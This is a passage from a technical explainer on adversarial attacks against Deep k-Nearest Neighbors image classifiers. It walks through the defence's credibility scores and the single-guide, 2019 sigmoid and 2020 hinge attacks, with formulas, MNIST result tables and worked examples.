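The label with the lowest nonconformity is the one with the most votes across all layers, with each layer weighted equally. Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75, and their MNIST network has four layers, so each image gets 300 votes.

The DkNN measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Sitawarin and Wagner note that this is equivalent to Euclidean distance when all vectors have length 1. The early layers are large (the first turns the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into 12,544 activations), so the DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing to speed up the search. The hash functions tend to put similar vectors in the same bucket, and the DkNN compares the input only with samples that share a bucket with it.

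### Credibility

A nonconformity of 20 means little until one knows what is normal for the network. Papernot and McDaniel therefore hold out a calibration set of labelled images, 750 for MNIST, and compute the nonconformity of each with its true label. If A is the list of these scores, the empirical p-value of label j for an input x is

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|},$$

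the share of calibration images whose neighbours agree no better than those of x do. The DkNN predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. A second score, confidence, is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

Suppose 280 of an image's 300 neighbours are sixes and 20 are fives. The nonconformity is 20 for "six" and 280 for "five". If 450 of the 750 calibration images score 20 or more, the DkNN predicts "six" with credibility 0.6. Suppose an attack then changes the vote to 170 fives and 130 sixes. The prediction becomes "five", with a nonconformity of 130. If only 15 calibration images score 130 or more, the credibility is 0.02, and a defender could reject the input as suspicious.

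The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework. Its guarantee requires the test input to be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026, *DANCE*). When this holds, the p-value of the true label falls below 0.1 for at most about 10% of inputs. A defender who rejects every prediction with credibility below 0.1 therefore loses at most about a tenth of legitimate inputs. But an attacker chooses the input deliberately, so exchangeability fails and the guarantee does not apply to the credibility of an adversarial example.

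### What standard attacks showed

Papernot and McDaniel claimed that the DkNN gives more reliable confidence estimates, makes predictions that a person can check by looking at the neighbours, and is robust. Their argument for robustness is that an adversarial example starts out resembling its true class, so if the network mislabels it, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class. The DkNN can detect this because the neighbours' labels change between layers. To win the vote in every layer, an attacker would also have to change the neighbours in the early layers, before the network has amplified the small change in the pixels. They expected this to require altering what the image shows.

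They tested the DkNN on MNIST, on SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). On clean images it was about as accurate as the network alone, scoring 99.1% against the network's 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN and 93.6% against 93.4% on GTSRB.

They then made adversarial examples for the network and gave them to the DkNN. Besides FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), a form of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. The accuracies under attack were:

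| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, budget 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, budget 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM, budget 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, budget 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, budget 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, budget 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
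| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The DkNN's good results in the Carlini-Wagner rows are weak evidence of its robustness, because there is no reason to expect a change just large enough to fool the network to win a vote over all layers as well. Papernot and McDaniel found that relatively few neighbours of the Carlini-Wagner examples had the label the network predicted, and they thought this was why the DkNN so often recovered the true label. Against BIM, the DkNN still misclassified more than four in five images on every dataset.

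Papernot and McDaniel therefore put more weight on credibility than on accuracy. On adversarial traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most inputs, while the network's own probability for its wrong label was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. High credibility usually meant that the DkNN had recovered the true label. Credibility was also low on images unlike the training data. When the MNIST classifier received letters instead of digits, credibility averaged 6%, compared with 33% for the network's probabilities. For the SVHN classifier, it averaged 15% on photographs of objects and animals and 18% on rotated house numbers, although Papernot and McDaniel write in their introduction that credibility is below 10% on unfamiliar inputs in general.

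None of these attacks used the neighbours, so the credibility results cover only attackers who ignore the defence. Researchers still test DkNN this way. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses DkNN to flag suspicious inputs when a base station chooses a radio beam, and tests it on adversarial inputs made with FGSM on the underlying network's loss.

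### Copying the representation of another image

To target the neighbours, Papernot and McDaniel borrowed a method from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016). The method slightly changes a source image so that a chosen layer represents it like a guide image of something else. The optimisation does not use class labels.

The method worked very well on the deep layers of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When each colour value could change by at most 10 out of 255, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs. In the second-to-last layer, the altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide in 71% of cases, so a nearest-neighbour vote would usually have gone to the guide's class too.

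Early layers were harder to match. At the same limit, the attack left 12% of the original distance between source and guide in the second-to-last layer, but 66% in the second convolutional layer. With handwritten characters and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

Against the DkNN, Papernot and McDaniel assume an attacker who knows the training set. For an input z, the attacker picks as guide sample $x_g$ the sample of another class whose first-layer representation is closest to that of z. The attack then solves

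$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f_1(x_g)-f_1(z+\delta)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ z+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Sitawarin and Wagner write it in this form. The formula in the DkNN paper uses the same symbol for the original, the guide and the result. Both constraints only limit each pixel to an interval, so the attacker can use L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser for smooth functions with bounds on the variables.

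The loss has a useful gradient because it contains no vote. The attacker chooses the guide once, before the optimisation starts, and $f_1(x_g)$ is then a fixed vector. What remains is a squared distance and the first layer of the network, which is differentiable almost everywhere. If J is the matrix of derivatives of $f_1$ at z + δ, the gradient is

$$2\,J^{\top}\big(f_1(z+\delta)-f_1(x_g)\big).$$

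The gradient generally stays non-zero while the representations differ, even if every small step leaves all 300 neighbours unchanged. If $f_1$ returned the pixels, the gradient would point along the line between z and $x_g$, and the attack would be the straight-line walk towards a sample of another class, apart from the limits on each pixel.

### An attack weaker than one that ignores the defence

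The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel give no success rate for GTSRB. They argue that these successes are weak evidence against the DkNN, because the altered images were either ambiguous or looked like a different digit. They support this with a grid of sample images for each dataset, and suggest that an ℓ∞ budget is a poor measure of what people notice.

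But the BIM results suggest that the guide attack was weak. On MNIST, the DkNN misclassified 83.2% of BIM's images with a budget of 0.25, more than four times the guide attack's success rate with a larger budget. On SVHN, BIM reached 82.1% with half the budget. Errors the DkNN already made before the attack account for at most 0.9 percentage points on MNIST and 9.1 on SVHN, too little to explain either gap. An attack designed for the DkNN should do at least as well as one designed for the network alone. Papernot and McDaniel could reply that BIM's examples have low credibility, but they report no credibility scores for the guide attack, so we can't tell whether its examples have higher credibility.

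The choice of layer probably explains much of the attack's weakness. Papernot and McDaniel combined the two conditions that Sabour and colleagues had found difficult, an early layer and small images of digits. On MNIST, strokes are nearly white and the background is black, so a change of 0.3 covers less than a third of the difference between two images at many pixels. The photographs in SVHN often have less contrast, which may be why the attack worked better there with a smaller budget.

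The same choice may explain the altered digits. The first layer has 16 activations for every pixel of an MNIST image, so it probably preserves most of the image. If so, an input can closely match the guide's representation only by looking like the guide. The altered digits therefore don't show that every successful attack on the DkNN must change the digit a person sees. Another perturbation of the same size might change the result of the vote and leave the digit readable.

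### Why the attacker does not need a copy

The attack assumes that if the altered image matches the guide in the first layer, it will also match in later layers. This is certain when the match is perfect, because each later layer receives only the previous layer's output. But later layers can magnify small differences, which is what makes neural networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, so an image that is fairly close to the guide in layer 1 can be far from it in layer 4.

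Sitawarin and Wagner call the assumption "excessively strict", because the attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours to come from the target class. On MNIST, 151 of the 300 votes are always enough, whichever training samples they come from. An attacker could leave all 75 first-layer neighbours in the correct class and still win by 225 votes to 75. They show something similar for a handwritten six that several attacks caused to be classified as a five. Of the five nearest neighbours they display per layer, those in the first layer were generally still sixes, while almost all those in the last layer were fives. One of the successful attacks was the guide attack with an ℓ2 penalty in place of the ℓ∞ limit.

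The loss can also fall without adding votes. Once a training sample is among the k nearest, moving the input closer to it adds no votes, but the loss keeps falling as the input approaches the guide. When neighbours are found by cosine similarity, the length of the representation does not affect the vote either, but a loss based on Euclidean distance still penalises differences in length.

Even an input that matches the guide's representation exactly can fail to change the majority vote in a given layer. The guide is the sample of another class closest to the original input, so it may lie among samples of the input's own class. For example, let k = 3 and let a layer place class-A samples at 1.5 and 2.4 on a line and class-B samples at 2, 5 and 6. For a class-A input at 0, the guide is the sample at 2. Moving the input to 2 reduces the loss to zero, but its three nearest neighbours are the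 guide and both class-A samples, so class A keeps the majority. The attacker would have to move the input past the guide to just beyond 3.25, where the sample at 5 replaces the one at 1.5 among the nearest three and gives class B a second vote.

An attacker who also wants high credibility needs more than a narrow majority of the neighbours. A vote of 225 to 75 has a nonconformity of 75, which may be rare among calibration images, so the attacker has reason to make the first layer's neighbours come from the target class too. But credibility depends only on how many neighbours have the predicted label, so they can still be any samples of that class.

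## The 2019 attack: many guide samples and a soft distance threshold

To change a nearest-neighbour vote, an attacker needs enough neighbours from another class, but any samples of that class will do. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack therefore uses a group of guide samples instead of the single one in Papernot and McDaniel's attack, and its loss roughly counts the guides that are not yet among the k nearest neighbours. The attack works on plain kNN and, with one more sum in the loss, on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN).

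### A sum of squared distances

The first version of the loss takes m training samples near the input z and adds up their squared distances to the altered input:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ z+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The target class is the wrong class that the attacker aims for. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if $x_i$ belongs to the target class and −1 otherwise, so descent moves the input towards the target class and away from the correct one.

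The negative weights can greatly shorten the path to the boundary. Take the two-sample example from the start, with z = (0, 3), a = (0, 0) and b = (2, 0). If b is the only guide, descent moves z diagonally, and it reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.80. If a is also a guide, with weight −1, the quadratic terms cancel and the gradient is 2(a − b) = (−4, 0) everywhere. Descent then moves z straight to the right, and it reaches the boundary at (1, 3) after a distance of 1, which is the minimum.

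But Sitawarin and Wagner took all their guides from the target class, because this worked reasonably well in their experiments. All the weights are then 1, and the sum simplifies to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|_2^2 \;=\; m\,\|\bar{x}-(z+\delta)\|_2^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the guides. On raw pixels, and apart from the constraints, gradient descent on this loss is a straight-line walk towards one point, however many guides there are.

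### Why the sum is wrong for a vote

As with a single guide, moving the input closer to a sample that already votes doesn't help the attack, and neither does moving it slightly closer to one that is still much too far away to vote. Both moves nevertheless reduce the squared distance. Its gradient is also proportional to the distance, so the guides least likely to vote pull the input most strongly.

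Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the guides are at (3, 0) and (0, 8), and a guide gets a vote once it is within 2 of the input. The shortest way to win a vote is to move the input 1 to the right. The squared-distance loss pulls the input towards the first guide with a strength of 6 and towards the second with a strength of 16. Descent ends at the guides' mean, (1.5, 4), which is 4.27 from both. The input never comes closer than 2.81 to either guide along the way, so neither gets a vote.

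The slides for Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 workshop talk, *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, illustrate the problem with k = 3 and five guides. The attacker only needs to get close to two of the five, but doesn't know in advance which two.

### Softening the cut-off

Let η be the distance from the altered input to its k-th nearest neighbour. A sample votes if its distance is at most η. Written as a function of distance, the vote is a step, with zero slope on both sides. Sitawarin and Wagner replace the step with a sigmoid, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-\alpha t})$, where α sets the steepness:

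$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|_2-\eta\big).$$

The constraints stay the same. A guide well inside the threshold now adds almost 0 to the loss, and one well outside adds almost 1. As α grows, the sum approaches the number of guides that are outside the threshold and so have no vote.

The slope of the sigmoid is ασ(1 − σ), and it equals the strength with which a guide pulls the input. For α = 4, the value Sitawarin and Wagner used, it falls off quickly on both sides of the threshold:

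| Distance minus η | Value of the sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0013 |

In the example with two guides, the input's distance to the nearer one starts 1 above the threshold, and that guide's pull is 0.071. The distance to the other starts 6 above the threshold, and its pull is about 10⁻¹⁰. The input therefore moves right, toward the nearer guide, whose pull grows to 1.0 as the distance falls to the threshold.

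The drawback is that the gradient almost vanishes if every guide starts far outside the threshold. A small gradient need not stop an optimiser such as Adam, which Sitawarin and Wagner used, because Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient. But it matters when the loss also penalises the perturbation's length. With a penalty of ‖δ‖², the gradient from a single guide 2 beyond the threshold balances the penalty's gradient at a perturbation length of less than 0.001. Even with 75 such guides, all in the same direction, the two balance at a length below 0.1.

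How often this happens depends on the distance measure. Sitawarin and Wagner explain in their 2020 paper that they had chosen the sigmoid for cosine distances, which are bounded, and that Euclidean distances are harder to handle this way. If all vectors have length 1 and, like pixel values, no negative coordinates, then no two are more than √2 (about 1.41) apart. A guide can be at most that far beyond the threshold, where the slope is still 0.014. But on such a short scale, a sigmoid with a steepness of 4 approximates a step poorly. With η = 0.5, a guide at distance 0 adds 0.12 to the loss and one at distance 1 adds 0.88, so moving closer to guides that already vote still lowers the loss.

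### A threshold that stays put

The correct η changes whenever the input moves, and recomputing it takes a new neighbour search at every step. Sitawarin and Wagner avoid these searches by fixing η before the attack starts. They set it to the distance from a training sample to its k-th nearest neighbour, averaged over the whole training set.

This average can be too low or too high. If the true distance at the altered input is larger than η, the attack keeps moving the input towards guides that are already among its nearest neighbours, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. If the true distance is smaller, the loss flattens out before the guides are close enough to be among the nearest neighbours. The first error is probably more common, because adversarial examples tend to lie between classes, where training samples are sparser than around a typical sample.

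Sitawarin and Wagner describe the old attack differently in their 2020 paper. They write that it set η to the distance from the original input to that input's k-th nearest neighbour, and they put squared distances inside the sigmoid. A threshold specific to the input would better suit digits in unusually dense or sparse regions, but it too would become less accurate as the attack changed the input. The old attack used for comparison in the 2020 paper may therefore not be exactly the one that produced the 2019 results.

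### Choosing the class and the guides

The attack first computes the mean image of every class and picks the wrong class whose mean is closest to z. It then uses the m samples of that class closest to z as guides. It makes both choices once, at the start. Sitawarin and Wagner mention that the attack could choose new guides as the input moves, but they did not try this or explore other ways of choosing guides in any depth.

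A larger m makes it more likely that enough guides end up among the neighbours. It also requires more computation and can lengthen the perturbation, because the perturbation is then optimised to bring in unnecessary samples as well.

For an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel has a lower and an upper limit, set by the budget and by the range from 0 to 1. The attack writes the pixel as

$$\hat z_i=\tfrac12\,(\tanh v_i+1)\,(b_u-b_l)+b_l,$$

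where $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits, and optimises over $v_i$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel can't leave its interval whatever value $v_i$ takes. The ℓ2 version uses this trick only for the pixel range and adds a penalty, $c\cdot\max\{0,\|\delta\|_2^2-\epsilon^2\}$, to the loss. A search in five steps raises c after a success and lowers it after a failure. By default, Sitawarin and Wagner set ε to 0, so the penalty applies to the whole length of the perturbation. They warn that their settings may produce unnecessarily large ones.

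### Extending the loss to every layer

Against the DkNN, which takes votes on the representations $f_1,\dots,f_l$ of all l layers of a network, the loss adds up the same sigmoid over the layers:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(z+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big).$$

Each layer has its own threshold, because distances differ in scale between layers. Backpropagation carries the gradient from each layer back to the pixels. The attack uses 75 guides, the same as the number of neighbours per layer. These are the samples of the target class whose first-layer representations are closest to that of z. With four layers, the loss has 300 terms.

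Unlike the single-guide attack, this attack does not depend on the first layer. If that layer is hard to change within the budget, its guides stay far beyond the threshold and contribute little to the gradient, so most of the gradient comes from layers where the attack can change votes.

### Plain kNN on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner tested the attack only on MNIST, reasoning that adversarial examples are even easier to find on other tasks. They used all 60,000 training images for the classifiers, set aside 750 test images for the DkNN's calibration and attacked the other 9,250. Any wrong label counted as a success. For plain kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner give k = 75 and cosine distance in their slides.

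The two baselines both move the input z along a straight line. The mean attack moves z towards the mean of the nearest wrong class and uses a binary search to find where the label changes. The other, which Sitawarin and Wagner call the naive attack, moves z towards the mean of a greedily chosen set of samples. The set starts with the nearest sample of any wrong class, then repeatedly adds the sample of the same class that is closest to the mean of those already chosen, until it has just over k/2 samples. Sitawarin and Wagner proposed this method because it takes less computation than trying every possible set, the number of which grows exponentially with k.

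| Attack on kNN | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.74% | – |
| Mean attack | 5.89% | 8.611 |
| Greedy choice of samples | 78.34% | 8.599 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ2 | 9.89% | 6.565 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | 85.14% | 5.282 |

The two baselines differ only in the set of samples whose mean they approach. Their perturbations have almost the same average length, yet the mean attack reduced accuracy to 5.89%, while the greedy one left it at 78.34%. This surprised Sitawarin and Wagner, who concluded that the choice of samples can greatly affect the success rate.

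The size of k probably explains this. With k = 75, the greedy attack chooses 38 samples, starting from the wrong-class sample closest to z. That sample is often an unusual digit surrounded by images of the correct class, so many of the 75 samples nearest to the mean of the 38 can still have the correct label. The mean of a whole class is a safer target because it reflects thousands of samples, but it is farther away, and the images the attack makes on the way to it look more like the target class to a person.

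The gradient attack's perturbations were on average 24% shorter than the mean attack's, but it also failed on more images. The reported distortions are averages over successful adversarial examples only, so an attack that fails on difficult images gets a lower average without being any better on the rest. This can't explain the whole difference here. The mean attack succeeded on about four more images in every hundred. No two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart, and even if the gradient attack had needed that distance for each of those four, its average would have risen only to about 7.5, still below the mean attack's.

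Both attacks make very large changes, though. A typical MNIST image is only about 9 away from an all-black one, and these attacks move it by 6.6 or 8.6. In their slides, Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that most of the perturbations on plain kNN are visible or change what the digit means.

The ℓ∞ version barely worked. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, and the successful examples averaged 5.282, so they changed nearly every pixel by almost the full 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that 0.2 was too small and that an ℓ∞ limit is poorly suited to the classifier.

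### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on MNIST

The DkNN results also include credibility, the model's 0-to-1 score of how well an input's neighbours agree compared with those of calibration images. In the "matched ℓ2" rows, the target perturbation length for both attacks was 3.476, the average for the gradient attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Mean credibility |
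|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| Mean attack | 13.13% | 4.408 | 0.017 |
| Single guide, ℓ2 | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.019 |
| Single guide, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.081 |
| Single guide, matched ℓ2 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.139 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ2 | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.048 |
| Gradient attack, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.104 |
| Gradient attack, matched ℓ2 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.376 |

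With the default ℓ2 settings, the gradient attack fooled the DkNN on every image, and its average perturbation was 37% smaller than that of the single-guide attack. The true advantage is probably larger, because the single-guide average excludes the 16% of images on which that attack failed.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the single-guide attack's average distortion is 2.660, against 3.476, but it covers only about one image in ten, presumably the easiest, because the attack reduced accuracy by only ten percentage points. The single-guide attack's two ℓ2 rows show the same problem. Their average distortions are almost equal, 3.459 and 3.435, while accuracy is 16.02% in one and 50.04% in the other. Without a limit near 3.476, the attack could use much longer perturbations on difficult images and offset them in the average with short ones on easy images.

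The matched test is therefore the fairest comparison, at 0.59% against 50.04%. The match is approximate because the attacks enforce the ℓ2 limit only through a penalty. Sitawarin and Wagner set the penalty's weight just high enough for the attacks to keep succeeding while rarely or only slightly exceeding the limit.

The mean attack also allows a rough comparison of the DkNN with plain kNN, because it moves each image along the same line whichever classifier it targets. The average distance to a wrong label was 4.408 for the DkNN and 8.611 for plain kNN. The gradient attack's average was also lower for the DkNN, at 2.164 compared with 6.565. The network makes the vote more accurate on clean images but seems to make it easier to fool.

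The ℓ∞ examples also weaken Papernot and McDaniel's argument that an attacker must change what the image shows. According to Sitawarin and Wagner, these perturbations usually spread over the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning. The ℓ2 attacks more often altered the digit itself, for instance by thinning the stroke that distinguishes a six from a five. Some altered fours had closed tops and could pass for nines.

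However, the single-guide attack was a weak baseline. The basic iterative method (BIM), which ignores the neighbours, had already cut the DkNN's accuracy to 16.8% with a budget of 0.25. The new attack cut it to 17.44% with 0.2 and to zero with 0.3. It is probably stronger than BIM, but by far less than the drop from 88.91% to 17.44% suggests. The 2019 paper's baselines include no attack that ignores the neighbours. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does list BIM, but its BIM figures for MNIST and SVHN match Papernot and McDaniel's exactly, so they are probably not a second measurement.

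Li and colleagues also report a stronger result: by attacking a neural network trained to imitate the vote, they reduced the DkNN's accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 1.49. They compare this with the 2019 attack's ℓ∞ result (17.44% at 3.476) and leave out its better ℓ2 result (0.00% at 2.164). Even so, 1.49 is well below 2.164, so the 2019 attack probably did not come close to the minimum distortion on many images.

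### How much the sigmoid contributed

The new attack differs from the single-guide attack in the number of guides and layers, the form of the loss, and the optimiser. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test these changes separately, so their tables can't show which changes mattered.

In a later paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) ran the attack on kNN classifiers that take one vote, on the output of a network's third convolutional layer. They removed the sigmoid and saw no "noticeable difference". The attack then minimized the sum of squared distances to the guides, usually 100 of them, which moves the input's representation toward the average of theirs. In this setting, the improvement over a single guide would have to come from using many samples, because their average is more likely to lie where the target class has a majority.

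The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the sigmoid may matter more for the DkNN. With four votes, the sigmoid lets the attack neglect a layer whose vote it can't win, while a squared loss would keep using the budget there.

Results in the same paper suggest that settings mattered a lot. For plain kNN on pixels, again with k = 75, the attack without the sigmoid needed a mean ℓ2 norm of only 3.14, less than half the earlier 6.565. Removing the sigmoid is unlikely to be the main reason. The classifier now used Euclidean distance, and the attack searched for the penalty constant in ten steps instead of five. Sitawarin and Wagner had put minimal effort into tuning the first version. To save time, they had checked whether an input was misclassified only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so the input could move well past the boundary before it was checked.

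### Rejecting inputs with low credibility

A defender who can't prevent wrong labels might still detect them by their low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of clean test images had a credibility above 0.9, while most adversarial examples from the ℓ∞ attack had one below 0.1. They tested the effect of making the DkNN reject every input with a credibility below 0.1.

Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, a loss of 7.7 points, which is within the roughly 10% that conformal prediction allows for. At a budget of 0.2, 28% of the adversarial examples still passed the cut-off, and at 0.3, 43% did. The attack succeeded on about 83% of images at 0.2 and on all of them at 0.3, so roughly 23% of all attacked images at 0.2 and 43% at 0.3 would receive a wrong label without being rejected.

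Sitawarin and Wagner consider 91.15% very low for MNIST. The drop would be larger on the other two datasets Papernot and McDaniel tested, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs), where more clean images have low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a better warning sign than a network's own probabilities.

The attack was also not designed to raise credibility. Its loss rewards votes for the target class, which raises credibility indirectly, but the attack can succeed with only a narrow majority. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed perturbations of about 3.476 and did not penalise shorter ones, mean credibility rose from 0.048 to 0.376 and accuracy stayed below 1%. They expected that more guides, more steps or a smaller η could raise credibility further, since a smaller η keeps pulling the input towards guides that already vote.

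## The 2020 attack: updated thresholds, guide samples from both classes, and the distance to the true minimum

The 2019 attack sets its guide samples and threshold η once, before the descent begins, and takes every guide from the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack recomputes the guides and η during the descent, takes half the guides from the correct class, and runs from several starting points. It also replaces the sigmoid in the loss with a simpler function.

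For k = 1, where the exact minimum is known, the new attack's perturbations were on average 11% longer than the minimum, compared with 39% for the old attack. For larger k, no exact minimum was available on MNIST. But GeoAdEx, a slower attack from 2021 that searches through Voronoi cells, found clearly shorter perturbations than the 2020 attack on some smaller datasets.

### A hinge in place of the sigmoid

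The new loss is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big\{w_i\big(\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta^2\big)+\Delta,\ 0\Big\}+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $w_i$ is again −1 for guides from the correct class and 1 for the others, Δ is a small positive constant and c sets the penalty on the perturbation's length.

Each term of the sum is a hinge, a function that is zero up to some point and then rises. Ignoring Δ, the term for a wrong-class guide is zero while the guide is within η of the input and grows with the squared distance beyond that. The term for a correct-class guide is positive within η and zero outside it. The sum therefore reaches zero when all the wrong-class guides are close enough to vote and all the correct-class guides are too far away to vote.

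Sitawarin and Wagner dropped the sigmoid because its exponential can overflow or underflow when Euclidean distances are large. If a guide is at distance 7 and η is 5, the squared distances differ by 24. With the steepness of 4 used in 2019, the sigmoid's slope would be about 10⁻⁴¹, which is barely distinguishable from zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The hinge pulls the input towards the same guide with a gradient of magnitude 14, twice the distance.

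But like the plain squared distance, the hinge has the fault that the farthest guides pull hardest. In the earlier example with one near and one distant guide, the hinge pulls exactly as the sum of squared distances did, so the input again ends up between the guides without winning either vote. The hinge therefore works best when there are few guides and the attacker needs all of them.

The constant Δ prevents ties. Without it, the loss can be zero at a point equally far from guides of both classes, where the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest a small value such as 0.00001, so that the loss reaches zero only when the point is at least slightly closer to the wrong-class guides.

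### The algorithm step by step

The attack takes the input z, its correct label, the training set and k. It has three main settings: the number of guides m, the number of steps p between updates, and the number of extra starting points q. It then runs as follows:

1. It records a very large perturbation as the best so far.
2. It starts at z itself and adds a little Gaussian noise.
3. It takes gradient steps on the loss. After every p steps, it chooses new guides and sets η to the distance from the altered input to its current k-th nearest neighbour.
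4. It repeats the descent for different values of c, which a binary search selects.
5. If the result has a wrong label and is shorter than the best perturbation so far, it replaces the best one.
6. It goes through steps 2 to 5 again from q other starting points, each a training sample near z from another class.

The attack updates the threshold η and the guide samples every p steps, because both go out of date as the input moves. For example, the input may approach samples of the correct class that were not among the original guides. A smaller p makes the attack slower, since each update needs a neighbour search. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend lowering p, within a range of roughly 10 to 100, only until the benefit becomes negligible or the attack becomes too slow.

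**Guides from both classes.** Half of the m guides are the nearest samples from the wrong class whose nearest samples have the smallest mean distance. The other half are the nearest samples from the correct class. Sitawarin and Wagner tried several rules and found this one better than the 2019 rule, but they give no figures.

For odd k, the recommended starting number of guides is m = k + 1, with half from each class. That half, (k + 1)/2, is the smallest number of neighbours that guarantees a majority. For k = 5, this gives three guides from each class, and the attack succeeds if all three wrong-class guides come within the current η. When the classifier applies a neural network before the vote, the descent may fail with so few guides. The attacker can then start with more, and the algorithm slowly reduces m after each success until it reaches k + 1 (or k, if k is even).

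The attack tries several starting points. Starting in another class is a precaution against local minima, which Sitawarin and Wagner encountered mainly on defences that contain a neural network. A training sample that the classifier assigns to another class is already an adversarial example for z, though usually a distant one. The length penalty then draws the input back towards z, and the attack keeps the shortest perturbation that still gives a wrong label. The paper's text specifies samples *classified* as another class, but its pseudocode requires only samples *labelled* as another class. With k = 3 or more, the neighbours of a sample labelled as another class can outvote it, so only the rule in the text guarantees that the starting point is adversarial.

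The attack also classifies the altered input at regular intervals and saves the best successful one, so the descent can overshoot the boundary without spoiling the result. The 2019 version checked only near the end. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the Adam optimiser with RMSprop, which worked slightly better.

A stronger version runs the whole attack once for each wrong class and keeps the shortest perturbation. With c classes, this takes c − 1 times as long. Both versions minimise only the ℓ2 norm, because Sitawarin and Wagner think gradient methods are generally bad at finding minimum ℓ∞ perturbations.

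### The changes applied to two samples

Sitawarin and Wagner give no worked example, so this one applies their loss by hand to the two training samples used earlier, a = (0, 0) from class A and b = (2, 0) from class B, with k = 1 and the input z = (0, 3). The true minimum perturbation has length 1 and reaches (1, 3). The threshold η starts at 3, the distance from z to a. The calculation assumes tiny steps and a penalty too small to stop the descent, and treats η as a constant when taking the derivative, as the algorithm does between updates.

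| Guides | Threshold η | Where the attack reaches its goal or stops | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | fixed at 3 | (0.34, 2.50), still class A | 0.61 |
| b | updated every step | (1, 1.5) | 1.80 |
| a and b | fixed at 3 | (1, 2.83) | 1.015 |
| a and b | updated every step | (1, 3) | 1.00 |

With b as the only guide and η fixed, the input moves straight towards b until it comes within 3 of it, which satisfies the loss and stops the descent. But the input is then only 2.52 from a, so a is still the nearest neighbour and the label has not changed, because the threshold that was right at z is too large at the new point.

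Updating η solves this problem. As long as a is nearer, η equals the distance to a, so b's term stays positive and keeps pulling the input. The input reaches the boundary, but it follows the same diagonal as the straight-line walk, so the perturbation is 80% longer than the minimum.

Adding a as a guide corrects the direction. With η still fixed at 3, the loss penalises points more than 3 from b or less than 3 from a. The pull towards b moves the input down and to the right, and the second hinge pushes it back out whenever it comes closer than 3 to a. The input slides along the circle of radius 3 around a until it reaches (1, 2.83), which is 3 from both samples. Δ moves it slightly further, so that b is strictly nearer.

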